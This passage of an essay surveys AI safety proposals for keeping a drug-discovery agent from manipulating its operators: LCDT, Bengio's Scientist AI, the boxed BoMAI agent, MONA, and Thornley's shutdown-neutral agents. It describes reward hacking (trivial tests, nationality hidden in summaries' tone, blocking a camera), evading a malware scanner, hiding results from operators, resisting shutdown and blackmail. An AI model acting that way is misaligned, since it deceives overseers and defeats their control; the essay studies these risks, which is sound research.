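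Suppose the disease agent will cure 80,000 patients if its operators give it more laboratories and 60,000 if they don't. They give it more with probability 0.2 after an honest report and 0.9 after an exaggerated one. An ordinary agent expects 64,000 cures from honesty and 78,000 from exaggeration, so it exaggerates. If the lonely agent thought beforehand that either report was equally likely, it assumes a probability of 0.55 whichever it sends. It expects 71,000 cures either way and has no reason to exaggerate. The path-specific objectives of the last section produce a similar tie by changing how training scores the agent, while LCDT changes what the agent assumes when it decides.

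The agent cuts the arrows only when choosing an action, so it can keep learning accurately how people respond to it, but it doesn't use that knowledge to choose.

LCDT is meant to prevent deception, not to make the agent behave well. In one of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, an agent earns 1 point for misbehaving during training, where an overseer catches it and stops it, and 4 points for misbehaving after release. It doesn't know which situation it is in. Many agents would do best by behaving well for a while, in the hope of earning the 4 points later. A lonely agent sees no benefit in reassuring the overseer, so it misbehaves at once and the designers find out during training. They can then correct it without worrying that it is only pretending to have improved.

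### What the false belief costs

Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that this greatly limits what the agent can do. A lonely agent won't even ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't believe that asking will make any difference. For the same reason, the disease agent wouldn't report its results.

It would also make bad plans that depend on how patients react. Suppose it must choose between two drugs, using these invented figures:

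| Drug | Cured, if they finish the course | Patients who finish | Actual cure rate | Cure rate the agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with severe nausea | 90% | 40% | 36% | 61% |
| Milder | 70% | 95% | 67% | 47% |

The agent thought beforehand that it was equally likely to choose either drug, so it assumes that 67.5% of patients will finish the course whichever one they get. A doctor would have noticed that more patients stop taking the strong drug because it makes them sick. The agent doesn't account for this, so it picks the strong drug and cures about half as many people as it could have.

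One reader of the post imagined a lonely agent that burns a person's kite. The agent must keep predicting that the person will probably fly the kite, because it assumes it can't have affected what the person decides. Another reader pictured the result as a person holding a string with no kite on the end. The first reader argued that almost any action changes what other people can do, so the agent must believe either that it never affects anything or that the world contains contradictions.

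In another example, a lonely agent deletes itself to free up disk space, because it assumes that its later decisions will be the same whatever it does now. The reply in the discussion was that the agent would do this in training, where its designers could correct it. But the same reader pointed out that a lonely agent will accept any amount of harm for a tiny gain elsewhere, as long as the harm reaches it only through other people's decisions. Correcting such choices one by one could take a very long time.

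A lonely agent can also change the effects of people's decisions without changing the decisions themselves. If a person is about to press button A, the agent can rewire the buttons so that A does what B used to do. The person still presses A, so the agent's assumption holds, but the person no longer gets what they chose. The post's defenders answered that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring. That helps only if somebody looks, and if people repeatedly correct the rewiring they notice, they may be left with rewiring they have missed.

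The limit also depends on what the AI labels as an agent. Shimi and Hubinger warn that if the AI models a person as a collection of gears, no part of which counts as an agent, it will deceive that person without hesitation. A commenter imagined such an AI reasoning that it could never influence an agent, but had found some useful inputs to biological neural networks.

LCDT seems best suited to work in which people are only bystanders. One commenter noted that if a human gives the reward, an LCDT agent becomes indifferent to it and does nothing useful. If a sensor gives the reward, the agent can work normally and has much less reason to trick bystanders into helping. A laboratory robot that measures how strongly compounds bind to a protein would fit this description.

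Shimi and Hubinger preferred to use a lonely agent to simulate a wise group of human advisers, since a simulator needs to predict people without influencing them. But a reader objected that an accurate simulation of people would contain parts that count as agents, and the lonely agent would wrongly think it couldn't adjust those parts. One of LCDT's defenders agreed that this was a real concern.

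### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would know about people but have no goals. It would explain and predict the world without trying to change it.

They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to act, and the pursuit of goals. They argue that an AI is dangerous in the relevant way only if it has all three. A Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very little ability to act, and it would pursue no goals.

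It would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and assigns each a probability. An inference machine then uses all of these theories to calculate the probability that a possible answer to a question is true. For example, if one theory with probability 0.7 gives a drug a 90% chance of working, and another with probability 0.3 gives it a 20% chance, the machine outputs 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%.

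Any question has exactly one correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions. A perfectly trained system would give that probability, so it could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Real training would only approximate this, but Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the correct answer, whereas more powerful agents tend to be more dangerous.

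The system would treat what people write as evidence rather than as something to imitate. If its data contained the sentence "this drug is safe", it would infer possible reasons why someone wrote it. The drug might be safe, or the writer might be mistaken or selling the drug. The system could predict a liar's behaviour without lying itself.

Bengio and colleagues think scientists could use such a system to design experiments, choosing those that would teach them the most. It could also check an ordinary agent's actions and block any that were too likely to cause harm. They say the checker would have to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might find a way round it.

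### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction still influences the people who read it. Suppose a clinical trial needs 200 volunteers and would attract 120 if nobody published a forecast. If the public hears a confident forecast that the trial will fill, 250 people sign up, but only 50 do if they hear that it will fail. Either forecast would come true, so a system trained only to predict accurately could give either one, and its choice would decide whether the trial took place.

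Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on the rest of the world. In the example, the only answer is that 120 people volunteer and the trial fails. The system then has nothing to gain by picking a self-fulfilling forecast.

This removes the agent's reason to influence people, but its answers can still influence them. If the operators publish the forecast, volunteers may stay away, and the trial may attract 50 people instead of 120. The forecast is then wrong about what actually happens, and it still does harm. Bengio and colleagues propose a further check, in which another copy of the system estimates whether an answer would influence the world in unacceptable ways and withholds it if so. However, somebody has to decide what is unacceptable, and withholding an answer can also influence people.

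The operators could also reintroduce goals by asking the system what an agent would do to cure a disease, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. Bengio and colleagues warn that this loop would turn the Scientist AI into an agent, even if nobody intended it. They also warn that a person could use the system to write persuasive propaganda, and a detailed model of people would presumably make it good at this. The operators' safety from such a system therefore depends partly on what they ask it.

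LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is trying to build the system. Its article *Goals Without Authors* argues that language models acquire goals in two stages. They first learn to imitate human writing, much of which expresses goals. Reinforcement learning then trains them to pursue goals more coherently. Bengio and colleagues had earlier written that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text does not pursue goals, so the later article gives imitation a larger role. It also repeats a report by researchers at Alibaba that one of their agents had opened a connection out of the company's network and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

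LawZero concludes that developers should train the core of an AI to judge whether statements are true, so that it never acquires such drives. The argument gives a reason to try the design but no evidence that it works. Comparing the design's usefulness with that of today's leading models would also require building a full-sized system, trained in a different way from those models.

### From a molecule to a cured patient

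Medicine is a good test of how much an AI can do without understanding minds, because the early steps are mostly chemistry and biology, while the later ones depend increasingly on how people behave.

| Step | Knowledge of people's minds that it needs |
|---|---|
| Choose a protein to target | Little, for most diseases |
| Design a molecule | None |
| Test it in cells and animals | None |
| Plan a human trial | Who will volunteer, take the drug as directed and stay to the end |
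| Judge the results | How patients describe symptoms, and how far expecting to improve makes them feel better |
| Treat patients | What regulators will accept, doctors will prescribe and patients will take |

Narrow systems have already contributed to the early steps. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports a trial of rentosertib, a drug for this disease, which progressively scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to identify the protein TNIK as a target and to design the drug, which blocks it.

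The trial randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting which treatment. The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 ml among the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of 20.3 ml among the 17 on the placebo.

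These numbers are encouraging but uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for that dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. The trial was also too short and too small to show whether the drug helps people live longer. Still, AI software found a new target and a new drug without needing to know how to influence its operators. People planned the trial, recruited the patients and judged the results.

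This division of labour keeps much of the agent's usefulness, at least for a lung disease. It would work less well for depression or addiction, where researchers have to understand the mind even to define a cure. Some of the later steps may need only the crude models that Yudkowsky would permit, such as the fact that a fifth of patients usually drop out. But an agent limited to such facts couldn't tell why patients drop out, or find a better way to keep them.

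### Removing what a model already knows

A program can fairly easily learn from protein structures without learning about people. General-purpose agents mostly run on language models, which learn from human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant noted in 2019 that an AI trained on human text and video was much more likely to develop models of people than one trained in an artificial environment. Developers who want a general medical agent that doesn't model people must therefore filter the text before training or try to remove what the agent has learned about people afterwards.

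O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on dangerous biology and equally well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted further training meant to teach them the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text). That is more than ten times as much training as models withstood when developers added safeguards afterward.

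The experiment shows that developers can keep a language model ignorant of a specialised subject, but human psychology appears in many kinds of text, including novels, news reports, emails and most conversations. Medical papers also contain some when they explain why patients refuse treatment. A filter strict enough to remove it all might leave too little text to train a capable language model.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. This weakness matters for a disease agent that reads its operators' messages, because every message contains information about the people who wrote it.

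## Does it help if the agent plans only a short way ahead?

An agent that reads its operators' messages will learn something about them, but if it plans only a short way ahead, it may have little use for that knowledge. Manipulation usually takes effort now and brings a benefit later. The disease agent might flatter a director this week to get a larger laboratory next month, or hide a failed experiment so that nobody switches it off in the spring. If it cared only about this week, it would have no reason to do either.

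A discount factor, *γ*, measures how much an agent cares about the future. If its rewards are *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the agent tries to maximise

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

When *γ* is 1, a cure next year counts as much as a cure today. When it is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call the agent myopic.

Suppose that flattering the director takes up a week in which the agent would have cured 10 patients, but wins enough equipment to cure 5 more in each of the next 50 weeks. With weekly rewards, the agent counts the plan as a gain of 240 cures if *γ* = 1 and a loss of 10 if *γ* = 0. The gain and the loss balance when *γ* is about two-thirds, so an agent with a lower *γ* won't flatter the director.

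Planning only a short way ahead does not prevent manipulation that brings an immediate reward. For example, an agent can still mislead the person who is about to mark its work.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduces a myopic agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with one door and a human operator inside. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. Each session, or episode, has a time limit. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

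The agent has no reason to affect the outside world, because:

1. It chooses its actions only for the reward it will get in the current episode.
2. Nothing it does can reach the outside world until the door opens.
3. By then the episode is over and its rewards are fixed.

Even an agent that knew exactly how to seize power would gain nothing by doing so.

Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The agent has to learn where its rewards come from, and it might conclude that its reward is either the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both theories fit the evidence as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting a chain of events outside that ends with someone changing the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee good behaviour.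 This warning also applies to path-specific objectives.

Their remedy concerns how the agent learns. The agent considers a huge collection of world models, which are programs that predict what it will see and what reward it will get, and it plans with the most probable one. Before any evidence arrives, the probability of a model that uses *ℓ* cells of memory during an episode is proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. With *β* = ½, a model that needs ten extra cells starts out 1,024 times less probable. Tracking the outside world while the door is shut should take more memory than tracking only the room, so this penalty on memory favours models in which the outside world stands still until the episode ends.

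A model is benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. The safety theorem states that, as *β* approaches 0,

P(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign model) → 1.

Designers can therefore bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough. The proof assumes that the true world is among the models the agent considers and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

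There is little evidence for the memory assumption. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, and found that those for larger environments used more memory. This fits the assumption, but results from small simulations can't show that it holds for a room and the world around it.

The theorem also does not specify when "some episode" occurs. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

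Cohen and colleagues also prove that their agent, BoMAI, becomes useful. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions, and the agent learns from them. The mentor takes over less and less often, and the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect it to earn far more. They think it could propose groundbreaking cancer research if the operator supplied enough data, even if the mentor wasn't much good at the subject. But nobody could run BoMAI on a real computer, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

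### The person left in the room

The room protects everyone except the operator, whom the agent must convince to earn its reward. The agent therefore has a reason to give answers that sound right, whether or not they are. Cohen and colleagues think operators can cope with this by trial and error. A team that discovers a faulty answer can go back better informed, ask for a new proposal, and use the next episode to ask for the best argument against that proposal.

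A more serious danger is that the agent might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues doubt that it could make such a threat credible, because it can act outside only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing.

BoMAI reverses the disease proposal, in which the agent acts freely on the world but leaves its operators' minds alone. BoMAI has a strong reason to influence its operator and no reason to act on the outside world. Patients could still be harmed if the operator took a convincing but mistaken drug recipe out of the room and somebody used it.

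### Borrowing foresight from an overseer

A purely myopic agent wouldn't start an experiment whose results arrive next month. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, kept the agent short-sighted but added an overseer who looks ahead on its behalf. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later.

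The estimate must not depend on what the action actually leads to. If the disease agent proposes a mouse study, it earns credit because the overseer thinks the study is worth doing. It earns no extra credit for that proposal if the study succeeds.

MONA is aimed at reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers wouldn't want. Some hacks take a single step, such as telling a user what they want to hear. Others need several, such as writing an easy test and then passing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the reward from the second, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA doesn't, so the agent learns to write them only if that step is itself approved.

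Farquhar and colleagues express this with the causal diagrams from their earlier work. An ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only on the current step's state and reward. The overseer's approval is part of the current step, so the MONA agent still has a reason to manipulate the overseer.

They also explain why punishing bad behaviour may not be enough. Suppose an agent learning to make money starts sending people ransomware, and a scanner catches it. Further ordinary training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. MONA wouldn't teach this, because compressing the code doesn't make the action look more promising to the overseer.

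### Easy tests, loaded words and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned any list unchanged. The limit lowered the MONA agent's reward in training but made it more useful, as measured by hidden tests of whether the programs worked.

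The second environment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. An agent that didn't use nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that did could score 1.

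The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. The monitor rarely objected to either agent. When the researchers switched the nationalities and nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

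The last environment was a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would detect the box and end the game. But the agent earned a point for every box, so it could score more by blocking the camera first. The overseer's estimates came from a program that already played as intended.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the rates from data the MONA team had released. Heath also tried replacing the perfect overseer with one that had to learn from examples.

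| Training method | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The first two rows confirm the original result but don't independently repeat it. The last row comes from a small pilot in which the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath blames the poor performance on too little training. That is plausible, but too little training would also make the absence of hacking less reassuring, because an agent that can barely push a box into a hole may not have learned to block a camera either. Heath's overseer also learned to predict which moves lead to hacking, whereas MONA's main attraction is that nobody has to recognise the hack.

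### When the overseer looks at results

The hacking can return if the overseer sees what an action leads to, even though this might seem to make the overseer more reliable. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as the overseer's judgement. The agent again put nationality into the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy picked it up without any training to do so.

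A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it was promising. The safest overseer judges an action only by whether it would help with a plan the overseer could carry out alone, but this also restricts the agent most. In the main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used a compromise in which the overseer predicts how useful an action will be if the agent continues from there.

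Designers can also let the agent look several steps ahead before it relies on the overseer's estimate. In the box game, looking further ahead helped when the overseer's estimates were poor, but looking too far ahead brought back the hacking. This pattern doesn't always hold. Farquhar and colleagues describe a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

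MONA removes one reason for an agent to hack its rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't. A model may already have other aims when this training starts. In the coding task, it could also cheat in a single step by writing a program that contains the expected answers.

### Patience and the off switch

Switching an agent off removes all its later rewards, so shutdown matters most to an agent that looks far ahead. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has studied which agents will interfere with their own off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his 2024 theorem about an agent that can prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button.

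Thornley's assumptions look harmless. He assumes, for example, that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. He also assumes that it likes a higher chance of getting what it prefers, and that it plans by working backwards from its last choice. He shows that if such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the shutdown button isn't pressed, it will reliably prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will press the button itself. Since most agents can achieve more while they are running, many would resist shutdown.

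Thornley also proved that more patient agents will give up more to control the button. Suppose an agent can work for ten more days, earning 10 points a day, if it disables its button. With *γ* = 0.5, those days are worth about 10 points to it now. With *γ* = 0.9 they are worth about 59, and with *γ* = 1 they are worth 100. The agent will give up that many points of today's work to disable the button. A myopic agent will give up nothing, but it also won't start a ten-day experiment to get the result.

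Alexander Turner and others argued in 2021 that agents that don't discount the future tend to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that their mathematics covers most ways of rearranging an agent's values, which is little help in predicting what any particular agent will do. It also argues that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat.

Thornley has proposed one such solution, which is to train agents that have no preference between shutting down and carrying on, because his theorem applies only to agents that have one. A trajectory is everything that happens between an agent's start and its shutdown. Thornley's agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. If it is going to run for 30 days, it would rather cure 60 people than 20. But it has no preference between curing 60 people in 30 days and curing 180 in 90 days.

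Having no preference between the two trajectories is different from valuing them equally. If the agent valued them equally, one extra cure in the longer trajectory would make that one better, and the agent would give something up to keep running. An agent with no preference remains undecided after such a small improvement, just as a person who can't choose between two careers may remain undecided when one employer adds £100 to the salary.

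Thornley adds a rule for cases in which the agent doesn't know when shutdown will come. The agent compares two plans separately for each possible shutdown date, and rejects a plan if it is worse than the other on some dates and better on none. The following figures are invented.

| Shutdown after | Cures if it works honestly | Cures if it spends a day disabling the button | Cures if it exaggerates results to get more laboratories |
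|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 58 | 70 |
| 90 days | 180 | 178 | 240 |

Disabling the button makes the later shutdown date more likely, but Thornley's agent rejects the plan because it would cure fewer people whichever date it is shut down. An ordinary agent would accept the plan if it made the later date sufficiently more likely. Exaggerating leads to more cures for both dates, so Thornley's agent exaggerates instead of working honestly. The rule protects the operators' decision about when to switch the agent off, but not their other beliefs.

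A critic of the proposal made a similar point about an agent that wants paperclips. Even if the agent didn't care whether people switched it off, it might manipulate them because they are useful for making paperclips. The critic added that the agent might build a second one without Thornley's restriction, because such an agent is simpler to write. Pressing the first agent's shutdown button would then achieve little. Thornley replied that his agents wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide such behaviour, and that designers could also train them to prefer correctable behaviour among trajectories of the same length.

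### Scoring usefulness and neutrality

Thornley and his collaborators tested part of the idea on simple agents in grid worlds. An agent collects coins until it shuts down, and it can press a button that delays the shutdown. Let P(*ℓ*) be the probability that it chooses a trajectory of length *ℓ*. The researchers gave it two scores:

- usefulness = Σ P(*ℓ*) × (average value of the coins it collects in length *ℓ* ÷ the most it could collect in that length)
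- neutrality = −Σ P(*ℓ*) log₂ P(*ℓ*)

Suppose there are two possible lengths. An agent that always delays the shutdown and then collects every coin it can reach has a usefulness of 1 and a neutrality of 0. If it chooses each length half the time and still collects every coin it can reach, both scores are 1. If it delays the shutdown nine times in ten, its neutrality is about 0.47.

To train for both efficiency and neutrality, the researchers reduced the agent's reward each time it chose a length it had chosen before. The agent then earned the most reward by varying the length and collecting as many coins as possible at each length. These agents learned to score well on both measures, while ordinary agents collected coins efficiently but showed little neutrality. Cullen and colleagues have since trained more agents this way.

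These results show that neutrality needn't make an agent bad at its task. But choosing evenly between lengths is only indirect evidence that an agent has no preference between them. The important question is whether a capable agent would refuse to give anything up to delay its shutdown, and the grid worlds contain no operators it could persuade to allow the delay.

### Years of work, one step at a time

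Curing a disease takes years, and most of the early steps bring no immediate reward. Thornley's agent could plan a ten-year project, since it may care about the distant future within a trajectory of any given length. BoMAI would have to work one closed session at a time, and it would have no reason to leave useful notes for its next session unless the operator rewarded it for writing them.

A MONA agent could work on a long project if its overseer estimated the long-term value of each action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if these estimates are perfect, the agent does as well as any agent could. If the estimates correctly predict the results of an expert taking over after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it picks the best action at every step, while the expert may not.

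The agent loses the discoveries that its overseer wouldn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably have marked it down. Suppose the disease agent could tell that a strange compound had a 40% chance of working, but its overseer estimated 2% for that compound and 10% for a familiar one. Training would steer the agent towards the familiar compound. Because of this loss, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 not to use MONA on the systems of the time, whose mistakes they thought people could still catch and correct.

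Longer steps would give the agent more freedom, but each step must be short enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm before the overseer next judges it. A month of unsupervised laboratory work could involve a great deal of deception. The agent could instead explain its reasons before the overseer judges each step, which might persuade the overseer to approve the strange compound. Farquhar and colleagues allow this but warn that it can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent can also persuade the overseer to approve a bad compound.

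## Can a disease be cured without influencing the operators?

An agent that has to justify each step to an overseer will change the overseer's mind many times before any patient is cured. The table follows an agent as it develops a drug to cure a disease.

| Stage | What the operators learn from the agent | What they then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target | Which protein seems to drive the disease | Whether to pay for another year's work |
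| Design and test compounds | How each one behaves in cells and animals | Which compounds to pursue |
| Plan a trial | The likely benefits and risks for volunteers | Whether to seek permission for the trial |
| Run the trial | Early results and side effects | Whether to continue, change the dose or stop |
| Seek approval | The full results | Whether to apply to the medicines regulator |
| Treat patients | Who benefits and who suffers | Who should get the drug |

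The operators want the agent to influence them at each of these stages. Some of them may also have the disease, and then the drug acts on their bodies. A drug for depression or chronic pain would also alter their mood when they judge the agent's next request.

The agent might still cure the disease without manipulating the operators, but a simple example shows that a limit on manipulation can easily remove honest influence too.

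### One drug and a safety study

All the figures in this example are invented. An agent has designed drug A, which works with probability 0.6, meaning that it cures the disease safely. Patients benefit only if the drug works and the operators approve it. The operators can't yet tell whether it works, so they approve it with probability 0.5 either way. By hiding a worrying result, the agent could raise this to 0.9. Its score is the probability of a cure:

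- honest report: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- hidden result: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

An ordinary maximiser hides the result. The designers could instead use the path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues, which scores every plan as if the operators made the decision they would make after an honest report on drug A. Approval then counts as 0.5 whatever the agent does, so both plans score 0.30. If hiding the result takes any effort, the agent reports honestly.

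But the agent could also run another safety study. This would mean losing the equivalent of 0.02 cures, but it would raise the probability that the operators approve a working drug to 0.8. A rival compound, drug C, works with probability 0.7, but the operators would approve it with probability only 0.1 because a related compound once injured volunteers.

| Plan | Score with approval fixed at 0.5 | True value |
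|---|---|---|
| Report honestly on drug A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hide the worrying result | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Run the safety study on drug A | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Submit drug C | 0.35 | 0.07 |

The agent skips the study because its score includes the study's cost but not its benefit. It then submits drug C, which the operators will almost certainly reject. This plan is worth 0.07, compared with 0.46 for running the study and 0 for doing nothing, so the limit has made the agent nearly useless again. The objective removes the agent's reason to deceive the operators, but also its reasons to inform them and to avoid proposals they would reject.

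Some systems exist only to influence people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises. Its purpose is to change what students believe, and according to the paper, it would be useless in practice if it didn't try to do so.

### Three repairs

The operators could ask for the study themselves. If they refuse to consider any drug without one, every plan has to include the cost of the study, and the agent doesn't need a reason to persuade anybody to run it. Medicines regulators already require companies to run certain tests. But this fails when only the agent knows which test matters. It may have noticed that drug A could react badly with a common blood-pressure pill, and it gains nothing by saying so. A compulsory study also doesn't stop the agent from submitting drug C, which now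 scores 0.33 against 0.28 for drug A.

Designers could deal with drug C by using a different default for each plan. If they fix approval at whatever an honest report on that drug would produce, drug A scores 0.30 and drug C scores 0.07. The same method would give the study its true value of 0.46. However, someone must then work out what the operators would have decided after an honest version of every possible report, which requires already knowing how to tell honest reports from dishonest ones.

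A third repair protects the operators' standards instead of their decision. The objective holds fixed how much evidence they require but lets the agent's reports affect what they conclude. The agent now has a reason to run the study and no reason to make the operators less demanding. But a forged study could meet the same standards. If forging a study takes no resources and the result is equally convincing, the forged study scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, slightly more than the real one. The operators would need an independent laboratory or another check that makes forgery difficult.

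### Telling information from manipulation

The second and third repairs both need a way to distinguish the safety study from the hidden result. So far the example has covered only the case where drug A works. Suppose that if it doesn't work, the study reduces the probability of approval to 0.1.

| Plan | Approval if drug A works | Approval if it fails | Patients get a working drug | Patients get a failed drug |
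|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report, no study | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Hidden result | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Safety study | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

The study raises the operators' chance of approving the drug only from 50% to 52%, but it makes their decision depend much more on whether the drug works. Hiding the result makes them more likely to approve the drug whether or not it works. This difference is hard to observe because the operators make one decision about one drug, and nobody sees what they would have done if the facts had been different.

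Carroll and colleagues discuss four features that might identify manipulation more directly: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. Under the ordinary score, the agent has an incentive to hide the result and a slightly smaller one to run the study, so having an incentive doesn't distinguish the two actions. A system can also manipulate people without an incentive, for instance by imitating manipulative writing in its training data.

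Requiring intent is stricter. A system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as planning how that behaviour will affect an objective. Under a test that Ashton modelled on criminal law, a system intends a result if it had other options, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The safety study meets all four conditions, because the agent could have skipped it and runs it to win approval. Testing for intent therefore can't separate honest plans from dishonest ones, although it does exclude accidents.

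Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if people are aware of it and agree to it, and coercion if they are aware but don't agree. Manipulation requires them to be unaware. The operators know that the study is meant to inform their decision, and they want to see it, but they don't know about the hidden result. Covertness therefore classifies both plans correctly.

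Whether an agent is manipulating people is less clear when everything it tells them is true. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who mentions real, recent plane crashes to stop a friend from boarding a flight. Similarly, the disease agent could send its operators accurate accounts of patients who died waiting for a drug, or choose from twenty honest studies the one most likely to impress them. The operators would know what they were reading but not why the agent had chosen it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general rule can specify how much people must know.

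*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good sign of manipulation but warns that relying on it can sometimes mislead. For example, an agent might announce that it will frighten its operators and then do so. Or it might honestly explain a drug's chemistry in terms that none of them understand, leaving them unaware of how it is persuading them.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives a more recent definition, which adds that the system must be covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them. This fits a shopping assistant that secretly favours one brand, but it fits the disease agent less well, because the operators gave the agent its objective. If it hides a bad result from them, it is using a secret method to pursue a goal they already know about. The paper also measures the effects of manipulation by changes in people's beliefs. That works in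 an experiment where researchers know that the AI is manipulative, but a change in belief does not by itself show manipulation, since an honest safety study would change the operators' beliefs too.

### When deception helps the patients

The fourth feature, harm, can give the wrong answer even when everyone agrees on the facts. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it. Let *h* be the damage done by a failed drug, measured against the benefit of a working one. The expected benefit to patients is

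- honest report, no study: 0.30 − 0.20*h*
- hidden result: 0.54 − 0.36*h*.

Hiding the result is better for patients whenever *h* is less than 1.5. If a failed drug does as much damage as a working drug does good, the deception leaves patients better off on average, and this definition does not count it as harming them.

One reply is that the deception harms the operators by taking a decision away from them. People make a similar argument about nudges, such as making organ donation the default, which works partly because few people bother to change it. But designers then have to weigh a person's control over a decision against a cure. Carroll and colleagues say that any division between harmful and beneficial influence will depend on such value judgements.

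### Where a person begins

Andrew Critch proposes that AI systems respect the boundaries of living things, an approach that avoids judging motives and consequences. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) defines these boundaries using an idea from statistics called a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. If you know the state of the inside and the blanket, learning more about the outside doesn't help you predict what the inside will do next. A person's senses might form part of such a blanket around their thoughts.

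Real boundaries leak, and a simplified measure of what gets in is

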